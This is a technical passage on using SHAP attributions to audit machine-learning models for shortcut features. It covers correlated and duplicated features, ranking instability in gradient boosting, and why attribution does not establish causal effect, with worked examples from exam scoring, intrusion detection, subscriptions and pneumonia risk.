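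TreeSHAP cannot be applied directly to an AI judge, because the judge is not a tree model. The auditor has to train a tree model to predict the judge's scores from features she chooses, and SHAP then explains that tree model. If she used only length to predict the exam scores, the tree model would predict 0.97 for long answers and 0.12 for short ones. Length's mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.425, compared with 0.325 when correctness is also included.

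If the auditor replaced the judge's scores with correctness labels (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), length would still have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.4, because 90 per cent of the long answers are correct and only 10 per cent of the short ones are. She would therefore find a strong effect of length even without gaming. To conclude that a judge's scores reflect gaming, she needs a separate measure of the quality the judge is supposed to reward.

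### A sensible plot and a failed test on real traffic

A later fault in Vela and Pellicer's system was much harder to see than the Kitsune timestamp, which looked wrong as soon as it topped the ranking. They had added a feature that counts events from the same source in the preceding 60 seconds, to help the model recognise port scans, in which an attacker tries many ports to find an open one. For one port-scan event, SHAP showed that this count and the numbers of packets pushed the prediction towards a scan. Vela and Pellicer judged this consistent with how scanners behave. They might have doubted the explanation because the number of different ports contacted, a typical sign of scanning, pushed the prediction away from a scan.

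Vela and Pellicer then ran the system on 16 seconds of real traffic from their own computer. It flagged all 111 events as malicious, although manual inspection had confirmed that they were ordinary web connections. The raw count did not adjust for how long the system had been monitoring traffic, so the model classified a busy computer's traffic as a sustained attack. They replaced the count with a rate per second.

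They say SHAP analysis revealed this fault and two others, but a ranking of inputs could have directly revealed only the problem with the count. The second fault was that the system's list of attack types merged port scanning with reconnaissance, the wider search for targets. The third was that the training software used a normal-or-malicious label and ignored the recorded attack type. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, in which the system divided the 111 events into 84 brute-force attacks and 27 port scans.

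After all three corrections, the system classified about 87 per cent of the same events as normal. Its macro-F1 on laboratory data was 0.6214, against 0.9932 for a version with the training fault. The difference doesn't measure the effect of removing a shortcut, because the new model had to distinguish 18 categories instead of two. The evidence from real traffic is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one short recording that the researchers had already used to find the faults.

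Earlier in the project, a model with 78 features had a macro-F1 of 0.9992 on laboratory data but classified a real password-guessing attack as normal. The security alert for the attack supplied only four of the 78 features, and the software set the rest to zero. A model with five features, all of which real alerts could supply, scored 0.9655 on laboratory data and recognised the attack. SHAP plots of the laboratory data could not have revealed the missing features, because those rows had all 78 values.

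### What the successful audits had in common

In the audits where SHAP helped, the suspect columns had names, so a person could ask why air temperature should determine water quality or why the date should identify an attack. Text is harder to audit this way. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied linear models that predict the outcomes of employment claims from summaries of tribunal decisions. They had a language model search 5,000 three-word phrases for any that gave away the outcome, and it flagged 200, including "sought to amend". A law professor and a doctoral candidate who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with each other on 73 per cent, while the language model agreed with the professor on only 53 per cent.

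The auditors also knew, or found out, how the data had been made. The decisive facts were a labelling rule, the dates of recording sessions and the publication years of papers, which a SHAP plot does not contain. The same was true of the hospital monitoring study.

The third common element was a check that didn't rely on the SHAP plot, usually retraining the model without the suspect feature. Such checks need a comparison to be convincing. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) used SHAP to find words in clinical notes that might leak the outcome, and masked them before training. It did not compare this with masking random words, and acknowledges that the effects might have come from masking in general rather than from masking those particular words.

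A small drop in performance after removing flagged phrases can also mislead. Watson and colleagues found that a model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases predicted outcomes better than human experts who saw the same summaries. Yet retraining on the text without those phrases barely lowered macro-F1, so an auditor who ran only the removal test might have concluded that the phrases did not matter.

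## Correlated, duplicated and re-encoded features

A dataset often records the same thing more than once. For example, it may give an answer's length in words, characters and lines, in three columns that rise and fall together. A shortcut spread across several columns can look smaller than it is, for two reasons that an auditor should distinguish. The explanation rule may divide credit among columns that carry the same information, regardless of which ones the model uses. Training may also divide the model's reliance among the columns, or concentrate it on one.

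Suppose the exam data record length in three yes/no columns (many words, many characters, many lines), and all three mark the same 50 answers as long. One version of the scorer uses only the word column. Another averages three trees, each using a different one of the three columns. Both versions give every answer the same score as before.

| Mean absolute SHAP | Words | Characters | Lines | Correctness |
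|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, scorer reads words only | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Interventional, scorer reads all three | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Conditional, either version | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.130 |

Correctness ranks first in the bar chart in the last two rows. But lengthening an answer, which changes all three length columns at once, still changes the score at least twice as much as correcting the answer.

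The two interventional rows differ because the two versions use the columns differently. If someone changed only the word column, the first version's score would move by the full 0.6 or 0.7, and the second's by a third of that. The conditional row is the same for both because they score every answer in the data identically.

### Why each of m copies gets 1/m of the credit

Mohseni and colleagues prove how far conditional SHAP dilutes credit in the extreme case. Let each of the features R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>m</sub> determine all the others exactly, as a word count and the same count in hundreds do. Let the model use only R<sub>1</sub>, so that its output is g(R<sub>1</sub>). As soon as any one of the features becomes known, so does R<sub>1</sub>, and with it the output. For a case in which R<sub>1</sub> has the value r<sub>1</sub>,

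$$v(\varnothing)=\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)],\qquad v(S)=g(r_1)\ \text{ for every non-empty } S$$

The whole change from the average to the output therefore happens at the first step, whichever feature comes first. Later features add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{m}\left(g(r_1)-\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

The m − 1 features that the model doesn't use get the same credit as the one it does. For the model that outputs only length, the credit of 0.5 for a long answer is split equally among the length columns, so each column gets 0.25 if there are two and 0.05 if there are ten.

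The formula assumes that no other feature is informative. In the exam data, correctness also carries information about length, so each length column loses less attribution than the formula predicts. With one length column, the mean absolute conditional SHAP is 0.271. It falls to 0.161 per column with two columns and 0.116 with three, whereas dividing 0.271 by the number of columns, m, would give 0.136 and 0.090.

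The total for the length columns rises from 0.271 to 0.348, while correctness falls from 0.215 to 0.130. With more length columns in the random order, one of them is more likely to come before correctness and be credited with the information they share. Duplicating a shortcut therefore shortens each of its bars but also reduces the attribution to the intended feature.

### Adding copies to a malware detector

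Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution on EMBER-2018, a public collection of features extracted from Windows programs. They trained detectors with XGBoost and LightGBM, and both reached an AUC of 0.990. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features to the data, the summed attribution of the originals in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061. This 49.5 per cent loss is very close to the 50 per cent the formula predicts for m = 2. The detector's performance did not change.

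This match disappears with more copies. A hundred copies of a feature should reduce the original's credit by about 99 per cent. But as Mohseni and colleagues increased the number of copies to 100, the loss for LightGBM settled between 40 and 50 per cent, which they attribute to the additional copies entering few or no splits. The XGBoost results were erratic, with a mean loss of 37.9 per cent and a median of 28.9 per cent. Some groups of features lost more than 80 per cent of their credit, while others briefly gained credit.

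This explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that the detectors were fixed. A trained tree has no splits on a column added later, so the detector can split on a copy only after retraining on data that include it. Mohseni and colleagues also do not name the SHAP variant they used, which makes the result harder to interpret. Both variants of TreeSHAP give zero to a column that no tree uses, so with fixed detectors the copies would have received nothing. Exact conditional SHAP would have credited the copies, but the originals' share would have kept shrinking as more copies were added.

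Most likely, they retrained the detectors, and training divided the splits between originals and copies. An exact copy reduces the error by the same amount as the original at every split, so the library's tie-breaking or random sampling of columns decides which one the tree uses. If so, the experiment shows how training spreads reliance across duplicate features, but it does not confirm the 1/m result, which is a theorem about the explanation rule.

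### How boosting favours the feature it picks first

When features are correlated but not identical, gradient boosting may rely mostly on one of them instead of spreading its reliance across them. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes the following mechanism. The example here uses an essay's word and character counts as the two features.

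1. The first tree can split on either count. Both reduce the error by almost the same amount, so a small chance difference decides. Suppose it picks words.
2. The tree captures part of the pattern, and the next tree fits the error that remains.
3. The counts overlap, so both are now less useful than before, but words keeps a slight advantage from having been fitted already.
4. The next tree is therefore a little more likely to split on words again. Over hundreds of trees, the small advantages add up, and words ends up with most of the splits and most of the SHAP credit.

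The third step is the least obvious. If each count carried some signal of its own, fitting the word count would remove more of its signal than of the character count's, so the character count should be the better choice for the next tree. Something has to outweigh this effect, and it may be the shape of the trees. A split at 200 words leaves errors that jump at exactly 200 words, and further splits on the word count can follow that jump more closely than splits on the character count. Caraker and colleagues propose the mechanism as a hypothesis, so the evidence for it depends on their experiments.

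The paper's most direct test used a group of five features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal influence on the label. The leading feature's share of the group's importance kept rising as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat when independently trained models with the same total number of trees were averaged. The rise in the single model is the stronger evidence for the mechanism, because averaging would even out any concentration of importance that falls on a different feature in each model, whatever its cause.

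Training each tree on a random sample of the columns weakens the effect, because the favoured feature is sometimes unavailable. Random forests should largely avoid it, because their trees aren't trained to correct one another's errors. Explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each feature, also limit it. They train on one feature at a time in a fixed rotation, with a learning rate so low that the order hardly matters (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*).

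### Rankings across retrained models

If chance determines which of several correlated features a model relies on most, retraining should change the SHAP ranking. Caraker and colleagues tested this on 5,000 synthetic cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. They varied the correlation between features in the same group from 0 to 0.95. The label was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so the five features in a group had equal effects on it. At each level of correlation, they drew new data and trained new models 50 times, ranking the features each time by mean absolute interventional SHAP. Their stability score is the average rank correlation between pairs of repetitions, which is 1 if the ranking never changes.

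| Stability of the ranking | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, Caraker and colleagues' own method, trains 200 models with random settings, discards the less accurate ones, picks up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their SHAP values. In this test it did no better than averaging SHAP values from 30 models that differ only in their random seed. Caraker and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit comes from training the models independently rather than from how DASH selects them.

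The very large model has about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as all 200 DASH models together, and it is the least stable at every level of correlation. That fits the proposed mechanism, but correlation explains only part of the instability, because the model was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated. Its predictions were also worse in that case, with a typical error of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the best tuned model.

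The differences in the table look small because a rank correlation over 50 features weights the top and bottom of the list equally, while an auditor mostly reads the top. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between the top five features in two repetitions was about 0.55 for the best tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

A much larger difference appeared in a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Of these measurements, 21 pairs have a correlation above 0.9, since a nucleus with a larger radius also has a larger perimeter and area. Only the training changed between repetitions. The stability of the feature ranking was 0.376 for the most accurate of 30 tuned models, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. Choosing the most accurate of 200 models instead of 30 lowered stability to 0.339.

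The size of the problem depends on the data. On California house prices, with eight features and milder correlation, the best tuned model scored 0.969 and DASH scored 0.978, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Caraker and colleagues added nonlinear effects and interactions to the synthetic label, averaging helped but did not restore full stability. At a correlation of 0.9, the best tuned model scored 0.811, the average over seeds 0.857 and DASH 0.887.

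### The attribution impossibility

In a second paper, the same researchers argue that no method can solve the problem completely. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attributions do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
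- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order and allows no ties.

According to their theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if, for each pair of features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature gets more credit and another in which the second does.

The proof uses two models, one that gives more credit to words than to characters and one that does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher, say words. A stable ranking must then put words higher for the second model as well. But a faithful ranking must put characters higher for that model, so no ranking can have all three properties.

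The theorem shows that when some models disagree, no single ranking can agree with all of them. Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show when such disagreement occurs. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of features and label unchanged, and that the kind of model in question is not built to rely more on either one. Then for any model that relies more on words, there is an equally accurate one that relies more on characters, with the two attributions exchanged.

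Real features are rarely so symmetric, and high correlation alone does not make them so. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their ranking differed between 48 per cent of pairs of retrained models. Average area and another shape measurement have a correlation of 0.82, but their ranking differed in only 2 per cent of pairs, because one is clearly more useful than the other. In a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three groups of correlated features but no unstable rankings.

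The disagreement also requires a source of randomness. With the same data and no random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost produced identical rankings for all 50 seeds. Part of the reported instability in the breast cancer data came from changing the data along with the seed. Fixing the training and test cases and changing only the seed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

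Caraker and colleagues' numerical predictions need stronger assumptions than the theorem does. They assume that all features in a group are equally correlated, that the groups are independent, that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits, and that the first feature chosen captures all the signal it can. Under these assumptions, the first feature chosen should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the others in its group, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratios were 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but even that overstates its accuracy for trees of depth 3, where the prediction is about four times the measured ratio.

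The problem was common in a survey of 77 public datasets. Twenty XGBoost models were trained on each dataset. A dataset counted as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order of the pair appeared in more than 10 per cent of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The proportion was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

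A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and both may rank near the bottom. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs that could qualify. The survey did not measure how often the top feature changed, so it does not support the paper's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of datasets. Caraker and colleagues add that the true figure is probably higher, since a test with 20 models can miss unstable pairs. But they give inconsistent figures for the chance of detecting a flip rate of 10 per cent, with 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another.

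Both papers are preprints by the same three independent researchers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. They checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-verification program, which establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real models. Mohseni and colleagues' XGBoost results provide some outside support, since they also show credit moving unpredictably among interchangeable features. They provide little evidence about the first-mover mechanism, however, because exact copies give the same gain at every split whatever earlier trees have done.

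### One deployed model and its possible replacements

A feature ranking that changes with retraining can still be right about each model. If one exam scorer uses the word column and its replacement uses the character column, interventional SHAP should rank the word column first for the original scorer and the character column first for its replacement. Caraker and colleagues write that a ranking from one model is not wrong about that model, although it may not replicate.

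An auditor therefore has to know whether she is studying the deployed model or the procedure that produced it. Suppose the deployed scorer uses the line count, and a new answer sheet with wider lines halves that count. The scorer will start failing long answers, but an average over retrained scorers, most of which use word or character counts, would make the risk look small. If the deployed scorer used the word count instead, the same average would suggest a risk that it does not have.

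Instability matters most when people treat one model's ranking as a fact about the world or the data. A medical researcher who reports that a tumour's perimeter matters more than its area may be reporting the effect of a random seed. Instability also matters for people subject to a model's decisions. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 per cent would receive a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used.

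Each of those reasons may be correct for the model that produced it. A lender that deploys one model and reports its main reason is not giving a false explanation. The applicant has grounds to complain because the reason, and possibly the decision, depends on an arbitrary choice in training, which is a fault in the lending procedure rather than the attribution.

### Several columns, or a few ranges

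Data preparation can split a single shortcut feature across several columns. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into yes/no columns, one for each value. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of smoking, which becomes "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". A model might lower a non-smoker's predicted risk partly because the first column is 0 and partly because the second is 1. SHAP then divides the credit between the two columns, and neither value alone shows how much smoking contributed to the prediction.

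Grouping a numeric feature into ranges can also lower its apparent importance, even though it remains one column. Hwang and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Without changing the model, they then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range. The person's SHAP value for age fell to 0.37, and age became the fifth most important feature.

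Two things can cause such a drop. First, the model receives a different age. If the median of a range lies across one of the tree's thresholds from the person's actual age, the attribution explains the prediction for somebody of the median age, not the actual person. Second, more of the background cases now share the person's value, and comparisons with those cases give age no credit.

An auditor can often detect the first problem by adding the SHAP values to the base value and comparing the total with the deployed model's output for the original, unrounded case. If the two differ, the explanation is about different inputs. A match does not rule out the second problem, so the auditor should also compute the background data from the values the deployed model receives. Anyone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature could exploit this sensitivity, so an audit should cover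 the data preparation as well as the model.

Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model on the ranges in some experiments. With fewer ranges, age became less important on average, and for some people its rank changed by as many as 20 places. A lower value can be accurate in this case, because a model given only whether someone is under 50 cannot use age to distinguish a person of 30 from one of 45, although it may distinguish them through a related feature. The same fall in the chart can therefore mean that the model relies less on age, if it was retrained, or that the explanation understates this reliance, if it was not.

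### Grouping, clustering and averaging

The simplest remedy for a feature split across several columns is to add the columns' SHAP values for each case, as Hwang and colleagues do for one-hot columns, and then average the absolute values of the sums. For the exam scorer, the interventional total for length is 0.325, whether the scorer uses one length column or all three. Adding the columns' separate averages instead, as the water-quality audit did, can overstate the group's importance, because two columns may push the same prediction in opposite directions.

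Adding the columns' attributions works less well for conditional SHAP, where the total for length rises with the number of copies. The auditor can instead treat the group as a single feature in the Shapley formula, so that all its columns become known at once. The attribution for length is then 0.271 again, however many columns record it. Neither approach shows how the attribution is divided among the columns. That hardly matters for three records of length, but it would matter if one column came from a faulty instrument.

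An auditor who groups features must also decide which columns belong together. The way the data were made determines this for one-hot columns and for columns that record the same quantity in different units. Using software to cluster other features by correlation can merge features that the audit needs to distinguish. In the exam data, the correlation between length and correctness is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would merge them. The chart would then show one bar with 100 per cent of the importance, and the auditor could not tell from it whether the scorer rewards long answers or correct ones.

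This risk is greatest in audits that look for shortcuts. A shortcut works because it agrees with the intended feature on most cases, so clustering by any measure of redundancy, including one based on how well two features predict the label, will tend to group them together. Automatic clusters can help find columns that may be duplicates, but a person should separate the suspected shortcut from the intended feature before reading the totals.

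Dropping redundant columns, or replacing them with a few uncorrelated combinations, removes the correlation. But Caraker and colleagues point out that the combinations lose the meaning of the original features, and that dropping columns changes the model's predictions and may discard useful information. With either method, the auditor is explaining a different model from the deployed one.

Averaging SHAP values over retrained models does not change the deployed model, but each retrained model needs its own training run. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced ranking changes within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Resampling the cases used to compute SHAP for a single model did not reduce them (18.8 per cent), because the instability comes from training.

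Convergence can be much slower in real data. In the breast cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still changed 30 per cent of the time with averages over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no changes with averages over 50, but they trained only 50 models, so they probably had no independent average to compare with. Their formula requires about 120 models for this pair.

They also offer a feature stability index, which divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values across models by its average importance. A high index is meant to indicate that a feature is correlated with others and that its individual rank is unreliable. In their synthetic data, however, the index mostly reflected importance. Its rank correlation with importance was about −0.99, so the least important features had the highest values. Among features that affected the label, the average index did rise with correlation,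 from 0.29 to 0.46. An auditor could therefore use the index to compare features of similar importance, but a high value alone does not show that a feature is correlated with others.

Averaging SHAP values across retrained models can also hide a shortcut. Suppose that each retrained exam scorer reads only one of the three length columns, at random. In every scorer, that column has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.325, compared with 0.125 for correctness. Averaging each column over many scorers gives 0.108 for each length column, so correctness ranks first even though every scorer relies mainly on length. Adding the length columns' SHAP values within each scorer before averaging brings the total for length back to 0.325.

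## Attribution is not causal influence on the outcome

If every student padded their answer, the exam scorer's mean score would rise from 0.545 to 0.85 and all 100 answers would pass instead of 50, but the number of correct answers would stay at 50. Length affects the score because the scorer relies on it, but it has no effect on correctness, which the score should measure. SHAP describes how features affect the model's output, yet readers often take it as evidence of what affects the outcome in the world, and then act on it.

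### Interventions, confounders and causal graphs

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Padding every answer is an intervention on length. Someone who only looks through the 100 answers finds that 90 per cent of the long ones and 10 per cent of the short ones are correct, and might conclude that writing more helps.

The gap could arise because students who understand a question tend to write more about it and also to get it right. Understanding would then be a confounder, a variable that affects both the feature and the outcome. It would make length and correctness vary together even though padding a wrong answer doesn't make it right.

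A causal graph records such assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the exam example, arrows run from understanding to length and correctness, and from those two to the score. An auditor can check the arrows into the score by running the scorer, but this can't confirm the arrows from understanding, which are a claim about students. Interventional SHAP sets the scorer's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues intended, so it concerns only the arrows into the score.

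### A simulated subscription business

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* how much a feature's effect on a model's prediction can differ from its effect on the real outcome. Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Lee, co-wrote the paper. The team simulated subscription renewals for 10,000 customers, so they knew every true effect. An XGBoost model predicted renewal from eight features, without access to two other variables that affect it: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into.

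| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plots | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts lower the prediction | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | More advertising raises it | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports raise it | None |
| Sales calls | More calls raise it, but too little | Positive |
| Economy | A stronger economy raises it | Positive |

The features in the first three rows are also the top three in the SHAP bar chart, so a manager who used the chart to decide what to change would start with the three most misleading ones.

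The plots describe the model correctly. Its predictions rise with reported bugs, which should help a finance team forecast revenue because customers who report bugs renew more often. Using another SHAP variant would not help much. The notebook supplies no background data, so the package computes path-dependent values, but interventional values should show a similar pattern because the model relies on these features.

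The attributions for discounts and bug reports are misleading because of unmeasured confounding. Customers with a greater need for the product use it more, encounter more bugs and report a larger share of them, and they also tend to renew. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation's code, a one-standard-deviation increase in need directly adds about 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. The largest possible discount, 50 per cent, adds less than 0.18, and each bug a customer encounters subtracts less than 0.02. Need is not one of the model's inputs, so the model uses discounts and bug reports as proxies for it, and need's large effect outweighs their own.

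The data include the confounders for advertising. The company spends more on heavy users and on customers whose product had a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often for other reasons. The advertising column therefore summarises two real causes, and because XGBoost penalises complexity, it may use that one column instead of the two causes. This error is harder to catch than the one about bugs, which no manager would believe. Many would believe that advertising increases renewals, and they might learn otherwise only after spending the money.

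Sales calls have a real effect, but some of it passes through another feature. In the code, an extra call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through the customer interaction it creates and 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. The model also receives the number of interactions, which almost duplicates the number of calls, and it assigns most of the shared effect to interactions. Dillon and colleagues got closer to the true effect by training a model on sales calls alone.

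The economy feature's attribution matches its causal effect because the simulation draws the feature independently of everything else. Customers in strong and weak economies are alike on average in every other respect, as if randomly assigned, so any systematic difference in their renewals is an effect of the economy.

An auditor can check part of this independence. The SHAP package can cluster features by how much information about the outcome they share, and the economy merges with the other features only at the last step. But discounts and bug reports are also fairly independent of the other measured features, and SHAP gives misleading effects for both. The clustering cannot reveal their link to product need because product need was not measured.

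### What double machine learning adjusts for

For advertising, Dillon and colleagues could correct the error with double machine learning, a method that removes the influence of measured confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual spend.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same variables, and subtract that prediction too.
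3. Test whether the leftover advertising predicts the leftover renewals.

Write Ã for a customer's leftover advertising and Ỹ for the leftover renewal. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is the slope of a line through the leftovers:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum \tilde A\,\tilde Y}{\sum \tilde A^2}$$

If advertising caused renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would predict should also have renewed more often than predicted, but they did not. The p-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85 per cent of the time.

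That result is a lack of evidence for an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. With usage and the last upgrade held fixed, the part of advertising spend that still varies stays between 90 and 99 per cent of the usage figure. With so little independent variation, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The simulation confirms that the effect is zero here, but a real company would have only the p-value.

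Double machine learning wrongly estimated that discounts have a large negative effect, even after adjusting for all seven other features, because none of them measures product need. The exam data similarly lack a measure of understanding, so the method would wrongly estimate that lengthening an answer raises its chance of being correct by 80 percentage points.

Choosing which variables to adjust for also requires causal knowledge. Adjusting for interactions would remove part of the effect of sales calls, because calls cause interactions. Dillon and colleagues advise adjusting when in doubt, because an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split effects, while omitting a necessary adjustment tends to create false effects. An important exception is a variable like a teacher's mark that rewards both quality and length. Among essays with the same mark, the longer ones will tend to be worse,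 so adjusting for the mark would make length look harmful even if it had no effect on quality.

When a confounder is unmeasured, the most dependable remedy is an experiment that assigns the feature at random. For example, the company could offer discounts by lottery. Sometimes partial randomization is enough, as when the company emails randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try a new product feature.

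Some researchers use SHAP to choose which features to pass to a causal method. Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, rank features of company insiders' trades with XGBoost and SHAP, then use a causal forest, a relative of the random forest that estimates how an effect varies between cases. They report significant relationships for features including whether the trader is a director. Using separate methods to select features and estimate effects is sensible, but the selection can drop a confounder that the causal method needs. The researchers started with 110 features and removed those that overlapped most with the others, which can remove a confounder because it overlaps with the feature it confounds. A confounder can also have a low SHAP value if the model predicts well without it.

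### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, before SHAP existed, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model was a set of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

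The association was real, and a model that used it would predict better on held-out patients from the same hospitals. But a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction would withhold the care that had kept such patients alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged them too risky to use. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

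Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 9,847 patients from the original project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains those effects as well.

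They could repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Deleting it would still leave the predicted risk too low, because asthmatic patients without hospital care are in much more danger than average. Redrawing it requires medical judgement, since the data contain little information about asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care.

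In those hospitals, asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives, so asthma may well have lowered the risk of death through treatment. This is not a simple case of confounding, and a correct estimate of asthma's total effect there could have had the same sign as the model's. The association was unsafe because using the model to guide care would change the treatment that the association depended on. Caruana (2022) notes that the model is suitable for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers presumably want to predict outcomes under usual care.

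Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition, a feature that causally affects the outcome can therefore still be a shortcut. An auditor has to ask whether the feature affects the outcome and also what will change when the model is used.

### Why SHAP alone cannot certify a shortcut

The subscription and pneumonia models both suggest a general argument:

1. A model relies on a shortcut only if its output responds to the feature and the feature's link with the outcome is unsuitable for the model's use.
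2. SHAP values depend only on the model, the cases it explains and the rule and data for filling in unknown features.
3. All of these can be identical whether the link is suitable or not.
4. SHAP values alone therefore cannot show that a model relies on a shortcut.

The exam scorer illustrates the third premise. Suppose a school uses it on answers that students wrote without knowing how it worked. Length still correlates with correctness, and the scorer judges about 90 per cent of the answers correctly. The next year, students hear that long answers pass and they all pad their answers, so every answer passes and half of the verdicts are wrong. SHAP values computed from the original 100 answers are the same in both years, because they contain no information about what students will do.

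An auditor can see without a causal study that a timestamp is a poor way to recognise an attack, because she already knows that future attacks will happen at other times. That knowledge supplies the second half of the first premise, but it is so obvious that she may not notice using it. Such features therefore only seem to contradict the third premise.

The first premise is more open to dispute. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on data that differ systematically from the training data, which involves no causal claim. On that definition, an auditor could show that a link is unsuitable by testing the model on such data, without drawing a causal graph. This has the advantage that a failed test is easier to agree on than a graph. The conclusion still holds, because the proof comes from the new data and not from SHAP values on the old data.

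Defining a shortcut by the model's failure also leaves open which shifts count. The asthma model might have passed a test at any hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. It would have failed where doctors acted on its predictions, but nobody could ethically have them do so just to collect test data. Causal knowledge helps an auditor predict such a failure.

The second premise needs qualifying because loss attribution also uses the true labels. But in the hospital monitoring study, loss attribution exposed a harmful feature only when applied to labelled cases from after the change.

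SHAP also does not fully establish whether a model relies on a feature. Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, and interventional SHAP can assign one based on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur.

### Causal knowledge in the Shapley formula

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing causal knowledge by changing the Shapley formula. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the orders in which features become known. They replace the equal weights with weights w(R) that the analyst chooses:

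$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_R w(R)\left[v(S_R\cup\{i\})-v(S_R)\right]$$

The weights must sum to 1. If the analyst counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds. The credits still sum to the same total, but two equally informative features no longer have to get equal credit. The method uses the conditional rule. It doesn't require a full causal graph, because the analyst can impose just the orderings she knows.

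Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric SHAP values to a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features in the ordering, which include education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary SHAP value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. This is useful to an auditor worried about proxies, but it doesn't show that the network uses the sex column.

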